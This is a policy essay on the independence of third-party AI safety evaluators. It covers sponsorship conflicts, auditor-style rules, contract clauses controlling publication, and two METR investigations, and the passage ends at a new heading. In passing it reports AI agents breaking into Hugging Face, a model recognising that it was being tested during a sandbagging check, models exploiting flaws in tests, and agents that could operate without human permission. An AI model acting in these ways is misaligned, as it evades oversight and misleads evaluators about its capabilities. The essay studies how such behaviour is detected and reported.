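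Developers also depend somewhat on evaluators. They want respected evaluators to vouch for them, and the public would probably notice if a developer stopped working with METR after a critical report. In August 2026 METR published an investigation of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, so an evaluator can publish embarrassing findings about a partner. But the attack was already public by then, and refusing an investigation would also have embarrassed OpenAI. An evaluator that discovers something nobody else knows about is in a weaker position. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

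### FrontierMath

In November 2024, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, published FrontierMath, a benchmark that tests models on very hard mathematics problems. Although FrontierMath is not a safety test, it is relevant here because the sponsor's role stayed hidden at first and Epoch later explained why.

OpenAI commissioned and owned the 300 problems at the core of the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions, but the first versions of Epoch's paper did not mention OpenAI. Epoch said its contract prevented it from disclosing the source of the funding or OpenAI's access to the data. More than 60 mathematicians contributed to the benchmark. Epoch told some of them that an AI company was funding the work, but it did not do so systematically and did not name the company.

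On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. OpenAI had run this test itself. At about the same time, Epoch added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to the paper. Many readers learned of the arrangement only in January 2025, when a pseudonymous writer criticized it on the forum LessWrong.

Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied on the forum that Epoch had made a mistake. He wrote that it should have negotiated harder and made openness towards its contributors a condition of the agreement. He also reported a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train its models on the problems. OpenAI could have kept this agreement and still benefited from the problems, for example by using them to choose between versions of a model.

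Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* (2025) then set out who owned the problems and who could see them. Epoch also prepared 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive, so that Epoch could check scores independently, and promised to give future contributors clearer information about funding and access from the start. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch's own test gave a score of about 10%, lower than OpenAI's. Epoch offered innocent explanations, noting that OpenAI might have used more computing power or a stronger set-up and that the two tests used different sets of problems.

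None of this proved that the problems were bad or that OpenAI had trained on them. But mathematicians had written problems for OpenAI without a chance to decide whether they wanted to, and readers in December could not tell that the company announcing the score owned the questions. Once Epoch had signed the contract, its good intentions could not fix this. A conflict-of-interest policy therefore has to cover contract negotiations, and an evaluator should refuse any clause that hides the sponsor. Advance access to the questions could do more damage in a safety test, because a developer could train its model to refuse those particular questions while leaving the underlying ability intact.

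### Evidence on sponsorship and disclosure

Medicine has much better evidence than AI on whether sponsors influence results. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017), a Cochrane systematic review, covers 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies.

| Outcome | Sponsored studies relative to others (risk ratio) | 95% confidence interval |
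|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on effectiveness | 1.27 | 1.19 to 1.37 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |

Sponsored studies were about a third more likely than others to reach a conclusion that suited the sponsor. They did no worse on the usual measures of quality and did better on blinding (hiding from patients or researchers who received which treatment), so a check for sloppy methods alone would have missed the difference. Lundh and colleagues suspected subtler causes, such as comparing the sponsor's drug with a poor alternative or reporting results selectively.

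Weak elicitation is the obvious counterpart in AI, since an evaluator can follow a respectable method without trying very hard to draw out the model's capabilities. The lower agreement between results and conclusions is also a reason to distrust a system card that gives only a conclusion.

The review's figures do not carry over to AI evaluation. The comparison is observational, and companies may choose to sponsor trials of drugs they already expect to work. More importantly, safety evaluations are meant to find harms, and the review's estimate for harms is too imprecise to rule out sponsorship having no effect. Nobody could yet repeat the review for AI, because unsponsored evaluators hardly ever test the same unreleased models with the same access. It is reasonable to expect some sponsorship bias in AI evaluation, but there is no basis for estimating its size.

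The usual response to a conflict of interest is to disclose it. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) showed that disclosure can make advice worse. In an experiment with about 150 students, some guessed the value of coins in jars that they saw only briefly from a distance. Others acted as advisers, who examined the jars closely and suggested a value. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and others if it was high. When advisers were rewarded for high guesses, some guessers knew about this incentive and others did not.

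Advisers whose pay depended on accuracy suggested about $16.50 on average. Those with an undisclosed conflict suggested about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict about $24. The guessers who knew of the conflict discounted the advice too little, and they earned less than those who didn't know. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), by the same researchers, offers two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect the listener to discount what they say, or they may feel that disclosing the conflict entitles them to be biased.

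Unlike a student adviser in the experiments, an evaluator signs its reports, and others can check at least some of its work. No study shows that METR, for instance, has become more lenient since it began to disclose its dependence on access. The experiments raise a greater concern about readers. The guessers knew exactly how their adviser earned money and still misjudged how much this affected the advice. Someone who reads that METR has an incentive to stay on good terms with developers cannot tell how much to discount its conclusions.

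Two further results suggest when disclosure helps. In the last of the 2011 studies, people discounted biased advice better when they saw it next to unbiased advice, which supports publishing an in-house result alongside an independent one. Sunita Sah and George Loewenstein found in *Nothing to Declare* (2014) that advisers who could choose whether to have a conflict tended to avoid it if they would have to disclose it. A disclosure rule might therefore lead an evaluator's staff to sell their shares, but it can't end the dependence on access that evaluators of unreleased models can't avoid.

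### Auditors' rules as a model

Financial audits are the closest parallel to commissioned evaluations, since in both a company pays an outside firm to check claims that other people rely on. Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, earned about $25 million from auditing Enron in 2000 and $27 million from other services. Koivula and Tlaie write that Andersen ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client. After Enron collapsed in 2001, the United States tightened its rules for auditors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and related rules now restrict auditors of listed companies far more than anything restricts AI evaluators.

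| Matter | Auditors of US-listed companies | AI evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Pay that depends on the result | Prohibited | No general rule; Apollo Research refuses it |
| Shares in the client | Prohibited for the audit team and close family | Recusal at Apollo and under a voluntary standard |
| Other services for the client | Several kinds prohibited, including bookkeeping and systems design | No general rule |
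| Moving to a top finance job at the client | One-year wait, or the firm cannot do the audit | No general rule |
| Rotation | Lead partner changes after five years | No general rule |
| Who appoints them | Independent directors on the client's board | Usually the developer |
| Who inspects their work | The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board | Nobody in particular |

Recusal is the easiest rule to copy. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that SecureBio follows, excludes people from evaluating a company if they or their immediate family directly own its shares. Recusal works when one member of a team has a conflict and a colleague can take over, but not when the whole organisation depends on the developer. A small evaluator may also have only one person who understands a particular kind of test, which leaves nobody to take over.

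*Key Institutional Considerations* argues that evaluators should not sell advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate, because an evaluator that helped build a safeguard would later be judging its own work. A ban on these sales would affect Accenture most directly. The objection is that evaluators learn things that developers need, and it would be perverse to stop a biosecurity expert from explaining how to fix a fault she had found. Auditors handle this by reporting a weakness without designing the new system, and an AI evaluator could do the same.

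Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. They also want mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and standard terms that would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. Many of them work for organisations that already test AI or might sell audits, including METR and Apollo, so they have an interest in the growth of auditing, though these rules would restrict their own organisations.

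Cooling-off periods have a serious drawback in such a small field. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths professionally. If everyone who left OpenAI had to wait two years before evaluating any model, evaluators would lose some of their best recruits, and those who did join would have outdated knowledge. A narrower rule would let former employees evaluate other companies' models immediately and make them wait only before testing their former employer's.

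Rotation raises a similar problem. Koivula and Tlaie suggest replacing a developer's evaluator after a set period, as listed companies in the United Kingdom must replace their auditors. But a new evaluator may miss things while it learns the developer's systems. Joseph Carcello and Albert Nagy (2004), in *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting*, found that fraud was more likely in the first three years of an auditor's relationship with a client, and found no increase in fraud when the relationship was long. When SecureBio has four days to examine a model, spending two of them learning the developer's systems would leave little time for the evaluation itself. Changing only the lead evaluator, as American auditors do, would lose less knowledge, but the organisation would still want to keep the client.

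### Paying for an evaluation without choosing the evaluator

The rules for auditors leave one large conflict of interest in place, because companies still choose and pay their own auditors. Having independent directors make the appointment helps, but those directors also owe their duties to the company. Listed companies pay a compulsory fee into a shared fund, but it finances the board that inspects auditors rather than the audits themselves.

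Several proposals for AI would go further and have developers pay into a fund that selects the evaluators. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each developer contribute 0.05% of its capital expenditure on general-purpose AI. An independent non-profit would run the fund and pay the evaluators. Koivula and Tlaie estimated in 2025 that the contribution would be roughly $10 million to $50 million for each leading company. They compare this with the average audit fee of a large American company, so cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

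*Key Institutional Considerations* describes a selection process in which evaluators would submit a plan for the evaluation, and the administrator would check their expertise, security and conflicts before comparing prices. The developer could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict or lacked the right qualifications, but it could not pick a replacement. The fund would pay for completed stages of work, such as data collection and the final report, whatever the findings were, so evaluators would not earn more for finding more faults. Part of the money would go into a reserve for repeat tests that neither the developers nor the original evaluator could block.

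A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports the idea. Industrial plants there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly selected half of 473 plants for a new system, while the rest kept the old one. Auditors in the new system were assigned to plants at random, earned a fixed fee from a central pool, and knew that others might repeat their measurements. In the second year, they also earned more for accuracy. They were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution.

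This experiment is stronger evidence than the medical review because the researchers assigned the arrangements at random. They changed several things at once, though, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the pooled money and how much from the repeat measurements. An AI fund that copied only the payment scheme might achieve much less. Repeating a measurement is also easier at a factory chimney than on an AI model, which the developer may have altered since the first test. A second evaluator would need the developer to preserve the original version.

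A voluntary fund can also remain dependent on the companies that pay into it. Meta placed $130 million in an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's content decisions. The trust, not Meta, holds the members' contracts, but the board still needs Meta to top up the money. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution with joint funding from the US government and carmakers, is a more encouraging example. It keeps its sponsors away from the committees that oversee and review its research, and in 2000 it published a reanalysis that confirmed earlier evidence linking air pollution to deaths, which industry had contested. Government money probably helped the institute withstand the carmakers, and an AI fund financed only by developers would lack that support.

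Developers have a serious security objection to assigned evaluators. A company that lets outsiders examine an unreleased model wants to know who they are and whether they can protect what they see. The right to object to an unqualified evaluator partly addresses this concern, provided someone other than the developer decides whether the objection is valid. Otherwise a company could reject one evaluator after another until it got the one it wanted.

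British financial regulation has a simpler arrangement that needs no fund. The Financial Conduct Authority can order an expert review of a firm and appoint the reviewer itself, and the firm pays. A developer could copy part of this by contract, for example by agreeing to pay an evaluator chosen by a university or a government institute. The developer would still decide how much access to give, and it could keep an unwelcome report to itself unless the contract settled who controls publication.

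## Who controls the report of a commissioned evaluation

A developer and an outside evaluator usually sign an agreement before testing starts, and its terms largely determine what the public can learn afterwards. Suppose that in the biology case, a non-profit evaluator ran the test at the developer's invitation and now wants to publish the alarming result. Clauses that the two sides agreed to before either knew the result determine whether it can.

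### Comment, redaction, approval and exit

A developer can have a right to comment on, redact, or approve an evaluator's report. With a right to comment, the developer reads the draft and points out mistakes, but the evaluator decides what to change, so the biology finding would survive. With a right to redact, the developer removes specified kinds of information, such as trade secrets. Whether the finding survives then depends on how broadly the agreement defines those kinds and who decides whether a passage belongs to them. With a right to approve, the developer can block the whole report, or threaten to block it to get softer wording.

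An exit clause lets the developer withdraw from an evaluation. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by GovAI researchers, describes a version in which the developer can block publication of the findings but the public still learns the evaluation's purpose and dates. If the developer can withdraw without public notice, the public may never learn that it took part.

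OpenAI has reserved the right to approve what outside testers publish. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) reproduces excerpts from its agreements with them. One agreement lets testers use their work in research and academic publications only if the use is not commercial, it reveals no confidential information without advance written permission, and OpenAI first reviews and approves the publication in writing.

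OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. But the excerpt doesn't limit the grounds for refusal, so its wording would also allow OpenAI to refuse because a result was embarrassing. OpenAI lists reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular that were published after such a review. The list shows that OpenAI has approved some reports, but not whether it has refused others.

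### An agreement from scope to dispute

The agreement begins with the scope of what the evaluator will examine. A developer can prevent an unwelcome finding by limiting this scope to a closed list of tests. If the list covers only the model with its safeguards on, the evaluator in the biology case never obtains the alarming result. The remedy is a clause that lets the evaluator pursue unexpected findings and tell readers what it could not examine.

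The agreement also sets out the evaluator's access to models, records and staff. If the developer can narrow this access at will, it can end an awkward line of inquiry without changing the report. Charnock and colleagues recommend giving evaluators access comparable to that of employees who assess the same risks, with a procedure for requesting more. The developer would have to give a specific reason for each refusal. An evaluator can also protect its readers by describing the access it had. SecureBio, for instance, reports which versions of a model it tested and for how long, and its policy is to say publicly if it considers the access insufficient.

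An evaluator cannot defend a finding without the records behind it, so it matters who holds them. OpenAI's excerpts allow for some agreements in which the evaluator keeps the rights to its work and others in which OpenAI licenses the work back to the evaluator. In an embedded assessment, the evaluator's notes may be stored on the developer's computers. A clause requiring the evaluator to delete everything at the end would leave it unable to answer a later challenge. Charnock and colleagues mention escrow as one option, in which a third party holds the notes under agreed conditions. This would keep sensitive material out of the evaluator's office and stop the developer from destroying it.

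If the only public account of an evaluation is a paragraph the developer writes in its system card, the developer can leave out the evaluator's less reassuring results. SecureBio therefore publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's where it considers disclosure appropriate, so that its findings aren't taken out of context. Publishing separately works only if the evaluator is allowed to describe the terms it worked under. One of the OpenAI excerpts classes the terms of the agreement as confidential information, which could stop an evaluator from telling readers that the company had to approve its report.

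The developer may catch real errors when it comments on the draft, particularly if the evaluator has misunderstood an internal system. But comments can also go on indefinitely. A deadline prevents this, as does a clause letting the evaluator publish after the deadline whether or not the developer is satisfied.

Redaction is harder to police because removing evidence can change what readers conclude even when the main result stays in. For example, Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly if it believed that a high score might block its release. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), the model still answered correctly. But Apollo also read the model's reasoning and found, in 52% of those samples and 0% of the comparison samples, at least moderate signs that it recognised a test. OpenAI published both findings. If it had redacted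 the reasoning as confidential, readers would have seen a reassuring result without the main reason to doubt it. A good redaction clause therefore lists narrow grounds for cuts, bars cutting a finding just because it is unfavourable, and lets the evaluator state whether the cuts affect its conclusions.

If the commissioning company has a right to approve the report, it can block publication even when the evaluator has full access, keeps its own records and writes an honest draft. The only reliable protection is to leave this right out of the agreement. A weaker one is to limit the grounds for refusal and treat silence after a fixed period as consent.

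Even an approved report can come out too late to be useful. The OpenAI excerpts define a non-public model as one that OpenAI has not released by the evaluator's proposed publication date, and they count each version of a model separately. The result in the biology case may well have come from a version without safeguards, which the public will never get, so that result would stay confidential even after the launch. Another excerpt ends confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, and lets researchers publish noncommercial work on generally available versions without approval. Neither provision would release the biology result before customers started using the model.

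Finally, the two sides may disagree about whether a passage is confidential. If the agreement doesn't say how to resolve this, the developer can threaten to sue for breach of confidence, and a small non-profit will probably give in. Charnock and colleagues propose a safe harbour, a promise by the developer not to take legal action over good-faith work within the agreed scope. They also suggest publishing unresolved disagreements alongside the findings. If the developer ignores serious concerns, they recommend that the evaluator go to a senior safety employee, then to the board or a similar body, and eventually to a government. None of these measures settles whether a disputed redaction is justified, so the agreement could name an expert from outside both organisations to decide within a fixed number of days.

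### Dong, Olivieri and the medical journals

Medical researchers learned from experience that approval clauses can let a sponsor block publication. In the late 1980s, Betty Dong, a clinical pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, agreed to compare Synthroid, a widely used thyroid drug, with three competing products. Synthroid's manufacturer paid for the study, and the contract forbade her to publish without its written consent. She found the four products equivalent, which threatened Synthroid's sales. The company, by then called Boots, disputed her methods for years. In January 1995, shortly before JAMA was due to print her article, she and her colleagues withdrew it because Boots had invoked the contract and the university would not defend them in court. JAMA published it in 1997, after the press had exposed the dispute and the company had stopped blocking publication.

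Nancy Olivieri, a blood specialist at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, ran trials of deferiprone, a drug that removes excess iron from patients who need regular transfusions. Apotex, a Canadian drug company, supported the trials. In 1996 she concluded that the drug was losing its effect in some patients and wanted to tell them. Apotex rejected her interpretation, ended the trials and threatened legal action under a confidentiality clause. She informed the patients anyway and published her findings in 1998. Other specialists disagreed with her about the drug, and regulators later approved it. Her case for disclosure held even if she was wrong, because patients and other doctors needed to know about a possible danger to judge it for themselves.

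In response to disputes like these, members of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) announced in 2001 that they would not publish studies conducted on terms that gave the sponsor sole control of the data or let it withhold publication. The committee now recommends that authors avoid agreements that interfere with their access to the data or their freedom to analyse and publish it.

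The rule seems to have influenced contracts, though other causes may have contributed. Michelle Mello and colleagues reported in 2005 that more than 85% of the medical-school administrators they surveyed would reject a clause that let the sponsor decide whether to publish, but half would let the sponsor draft the article.

OpenAI's 2025 approval clause is worded about as restrictively as the one Dong signed. But the journal editors could put pressure on drug companies in a way that nobody can on AI developers. Drug companies want their trials in respected journals because publication there helps persuade doctors to prescribe their drugs. AI developers report safety evaluations in system cards on their own websites, which don't need an editor's approval.

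### What evaluators ask for

The closest counterpart to the editors' rule is AEF-1, a standard produced by the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of organisations that test AI. SecureBio helped write the standard and follows it. Under AEF-1, SecureBio controls its methods, its analysis and the text of its public reports. Developers see a report before publication and can identify confidential business information for removal, but they may not redact unfavourable findings. If SecureBio removes anything, it states whether the removal materially affects its conclusions. SecureBio also withholds material that could help someone build a biological weapon. It makes that decision itself, sometimes after consulting outside experts.

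In September 2026 the forum followed the standard with a public letter on embedded assessments. According to Reuters, more than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed it. They called for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

Medical editors can enforce their rule by rejecting an article, but evaluators can only refuse to sign the contract. A developer that dislikes their terms can then look for a less demanding evaluator. AEF-1 will therefore constrain developers only if the public or a regulator gives little weight to reports from evaluators who accepted worse terms.

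Industry documents contain much less about publication. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, expects outside evaluators to maintain confidentiality agreements and wants them to receive only the information necessary. It values clear methods and comprehensive reporting of results, but its report on third-party assessments sets out no right for evaluators to publish.

OpenAI's May 2026 playbook explains well what a useful report contains but leaves a similar gap over who controls it. In one of its examples, METR initially estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had sometimes exploited flaws in the tests, and excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. OpenAI therefore wants evaluators to explain which results they discounted and why. It makes such detail subject to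 "any security or confidentiality concerns" but does not specify who judges those concerns or who approves the report, so an evaluator could follow the playbook fully and still need permission to publish.

### The negotiations of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that embedded evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Under his proposal, as Charnock and colleagues describe it, a developer could redact material that was security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. OpenAI agreed days later that evaluators should have "editorial independence". It said that evaluators should control their findings while developers protect sensitive information, and that the two should agree on scope and access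 before testing.

In October Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the private negotiations, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Both companies still wanted strict editorial control on 5 October, these people said. By 8 October, according to one person, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on. Reuters also saw an existing contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

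Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said it had made clear to evaluators it had worked with before, in current talks, that they control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they publish. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while they learn how its models operate and establish a working relationship with the company. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice is to redact confidential information, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

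The sources were anonymous and may have had an interest in the outcome, so their claims call for some caution. But neither company's reply fully contradicts them. Anthropic objected to the word "all" in the description of its discussions, but confirmed that it wants approval rights over some reports. OpenAI's denial concerned the full text, which leaves open how much evidence it would expect to remove. Anthropic's reason for treating newcomers differently is weak. A new evaluator may well misunderstand an internal system, but Anthropic could correct the mistake if it had a right to comment, so approval rights would be useful mainly when the evaluator has heard the correction and still disagrees.

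The distinction could matter immediately, because Accenture's team at Anthropic comes from Faculty, its specialist AI business, and the details of Faculty's access and reporting were still under discussion in October. If Anthropic classes Faculty as new, Faculty's early reports would need Anthropic's approval, which is hard to reconcile with what Amodei promised in September. The White House Accord that both companies signed that month calls for independent evaluation but does not regulate such terms.

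OpenAI signed agreements with outside organisations on 16 November, sooner than the October reports might have suggested. Three of them, Apollo, METR and Transluce, evaluate AI systems, and the fourth, Goodfire, studies the internal workings of models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Apollo's account of its terms. Six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports with their methods, conclusions and limitations. OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be redacted, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

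These terms are a clear improvement on the 2025 approval clause, but one provision is more troublesome. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects OpenAI from a careless remark that turns out to be false. But if an employee described a serious failure and Apollo found no other evidence of it, OpenAI could keep the account out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo may still disclose that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

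thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that they did not get the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Under the November agreements, evaluators get some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs.

### Two METR investigations

Two evaluations that METR completed in 2026 show how publication terms work in practice. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored those models. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start operating on a small scale without human knowledge or permission, but could not make such an operation very hard to stop.

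METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved the non-public information that METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve that report, but METR sent them a courtesy draft a week before the planned publication date and made minor edits in response to their feedback.

In the other investigation, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, examined the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, spread over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. If an agreement had ended their access after two days, they would have had much weaker evidence for their report.

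| Term | Frontier Risk Report | Hugging Face investigation |
|---|---|---|
| What the company could remove | Any non-public information about itself | Any non-public information outside an agreed description of the scope and terms |
| Could the company leave unnoticed? | Yes, until it approved its non-public information for the report | The agreed description was safe from redaction |
| Changes after the company saw a draft | Minor edits for accuracy or added information | Edits to structure, emphasis, clarity and tone |
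| What the evaluators told readers about redactions | No important ones beyond those noted in the report | Nothing else important to the conclusions was missing |

Because companies could leave silently, the Frontier Risk Report is hard to interpret as a picture of the industry. If a fifth company had taken part, disliked its private report and left, readers would not know. The Hugging Face terms were better in this respect because OpenAI could not redact the agreed description of the work, though it could remove almost everything else that was not already public.

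Readers of both reports also have to rely on the evaluators' view of which redactions matter. METR acknowledges that this judgement was subjective and that companies removed interesting supporting details without a note in the text. METR could have marked every cut, as courts often do when they release redacted documents, though marks can sometimes help a competitor guess what was removed.

METR wrote that its need for good working relationships also affected how it designed the Frontier Risk Report and the judgements it made along the way. It had a relatively high bar for challenging redactions, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR and Redwood said the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the Hugging Face report. They stood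 by their findings and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them.

Leaving out a weak and marginal claim is ordinary good editing, but METR did so partly to preserve a relationship, and outsiders cannot check its threshold for omitting claims. A commitment to continuous access would reduce this pressure if the developer could not cancel it after a harsh report.

### Four levels of public disclosure

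Charnock and colleagues distinguish four amounts of information that the public might receive from an embedded assessment.

1. The public learns nothing, not even that the assessment took place.
2. The evaluator announces the developer's name and the purpose and dates of the assessment, but no findings.
3. The evaluator publishes a summary of the scope, main findings, access, limitations and recommendations.
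4. The evaluator publishes a detailed report that also explains the methods, the evidence and the questions it could not resolve.

At the lowest level, the work can still do some good. When METR assessed Anthropic's internal monitoring in March 2026, Anthropic fixed one fault within 24 hours of hearing about it, without needing a public report. But if Anthropic had ignored the fault, only publication or a complaint to someone with authority would have put pressure on the company.

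Announcing an evaluation without its findings may mislead the public more than silence would. In the biology case, the public would learn that independent experts had examined the model before its release, and many people would be reassured even though the experts had found what the public fears. A summary would correct that impression if it included the finding, but an outside biologist would need the detailed report to judge the method.

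Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every quarter, along with a published response stating which recommendations the developer will adopt. They accept that an exit clause could persuade reluctant companies to take part. But the clause would also let a developer that promised a detailed report move down their scale to an announcement if the findings are bad, or publish nothing if the exit can be silent. That may be reasonable for a first pilot, since the alternative could be no assessment at all. It is a poor basis for a permanent arrangement, because the detailed reports that get published will tend to be the ones developers find acceptable.

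### The trade-secret argument

Developers mainly cite trade secrets to defend their control. According to Reuters, Anthropic and OpenAI worried that evaluators working inside the companies could take proprietary information to rivals. The parties discussed having employees observe the evaluators and barring evaluators from working inside two developers at once.

A right to approve reports would not stop someone from taking a training method to a competitor, because they would have no need to put it in a public report. Charnock and colleagues list precautions that address this risk much better, such as company-managed laptops, records of what evaluators open, limits on taking copies away and waiting periods before evaluators can join a competitor. They also argue that on-site work can be more secure than remote access to the same systems.

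A report can itself reveal a secret, so the strength of the secrecy argument depends on the passage. An explanation of how a particular training exercise taught a model to deceive its developers may well disclose a training method, while a statement that a model gives novices substantial help with a weapon does not. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that information the companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with information relevant to a model's risk. This overlap is probably greatest when evaluators examine how a company trains its models, which is also where embedded assessments could add the most to ordinary testing.

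A narrow right to redact can deal with most such passages. The evaluator could publish the conclusion, leave out the recipe and tell readers about the omission. It might also describe a few examples instead of a whole collection. Charnock and colleagues cite Apollo's view that training data of this kind is sensitive mainly when shared in bulk.

Sometimes an evaluation's conclusion has commercial value. Competitors can learn what is coming from a high score on an unreleased model, so a developer can reasonably ask an evaluator to wait until the launch to publish. That request makes no sense for a model the company intends to use only internally, because it would never launch. An agreement should therefore set a latest publication date that does not depend on the developer's plans.

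The Frontier Risk Report is some evidence that companies can do without approval rights. In the pilot, four competing companies showed their internal models to the same evaluator and let it publish a joint report that none of them could veto. But each company could redact its own information and withdraw without explanation, so the pilot doesn't show that they would accept less protection than that.

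Charnock and colleagues also compare embedded evaluators with the inspectors whom American regulators station at nuclear plants and the largest banks. These inspectors see valuable secrets every day, which suggests that a company can give outsiders deep access without being ruined. The comparison is less helpful on publication, because the nuclear regulator publishes most of its inspection reports while bank regulators keep their examination ratings confidential. Both kinds of regulator can also legally require changes, so they depend less on publicity than a private evaluator does.

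In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's industry department, ISED, proposes that evaluators maximise transparency by default. An evaluation agreement that followed this default would require the developer to justify each passage it wants removed. OpenAI's 2025 clause instead required the evaluator to ask for permission. Trade secrets are a good reason to let a developer argue for particular cuts, preferably to someone who works for neither side, but not to give it a veto over the report.

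## Reasons for withholding results and what to disclose anyway

Even an evaluator with full control of its report has to leave some things out, as SecureBio does with material that could help someone build a biological weapon. But a company could give the same reason for withholding an embarrassing result. Each reason for withholding covers only certain material, often for a limited time, and an outsider can usually check whether it applies.

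### Help to attackers and unpatched flaws

Some tests of biological or cyber risk contain detailed questions and answers about making weapons or attacking computers. ISED warns that evaluators cannot safely publish these, and that a full account of how testers got past a model's safeguards would amount to instructions. This danger justifies removing the questions and answers, the names of pathogens and the prompts that worked. It rarely justifies removing the score, which might help an attacker choose a model but wouldn't show how to misuse it.

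Knowledge about pathogens stays dangerous, so these details can be withheld permanently. To show that safety is not a pretext, evaluators can describe how they built and checked the question set, and perhaps add invented examples, as ISED suggests. Under STREAM, a developer may leave out sensitive details if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishes that body's statement about them. If a developer won't show the material even to a vetted expert, it probably has a reason other than safety for withholding it.

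An unrepaired flaw justifies secrecy for a shorter time. CyberScoop reported in 2025 that researchers had combined several flaws to take over another user's AI agent, and that the attack worked half the time. A success rate like this shows how serious a flaw is without revealing how to exploit it. Evaluators can withhold the details until the flaw is repaired, but they need a deadline. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days before it publishes. An AI evaluator could announce a similar deadline when it reports a flaw to the developer, and outsiders would notice if it passed without publication.

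Jailbreaks are harder to repair than ordinary software faults. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that jailbreaks keep succeeding as both attacks and defences develop, so a developer could call its model unpatched indefinitely. If anyone can download the model, the developer also cannot repair existing copies. After the deadline, the evaluator could therefore publish the kind of flaw and how often the jailbreak worked, while withholding the exact prompts.

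### Trade secrets and other people's information

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) lists what a developer may want to hide, including its model's design, its training methods and data, and the details of its safeguards. The paper cites an estimate that technical advances halve the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. If that is roughly right, many training methods lose most of their commercial value within a few years. A redaction that protects a training method should therefore have an expiry date, after which the developer has to justify it again.

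A developer may also resist naming the exact version that an evaluator tested, because the name could reveal something about the design. Bucknall and colleagues suggest using an arbitrary identifier, which reveals nothing about the model but lets readers check whether the company is selling the version that was tested. They also point out less respectable motives for secrecy. A company could swap versions between the test and the launch, and withholding details of its training data can help it avoid copyright claims. An expert bound by confidentiality could detect a pretext by reading the unredacted passage and judging whether a competitor could use it.

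Evaluation records may also contain users' conversations or the names of people who graded answers. Removing identities permanently is reasonable, and readers lose little when it is done. STREAM lets a developer omit details that would identify individual graders but still requires it to report their qualifications. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) likewise suggests describing evaluators' backgrounds anonymously and as a group. If a developer cites a supplier's or customer's confidentiality, the evaluator can ask that company whether it objects to disclosure. A secrecy clause that the developer wrote for its own benefit shouldn't count as a reason to withhold results.

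### Test questions that leak into training data

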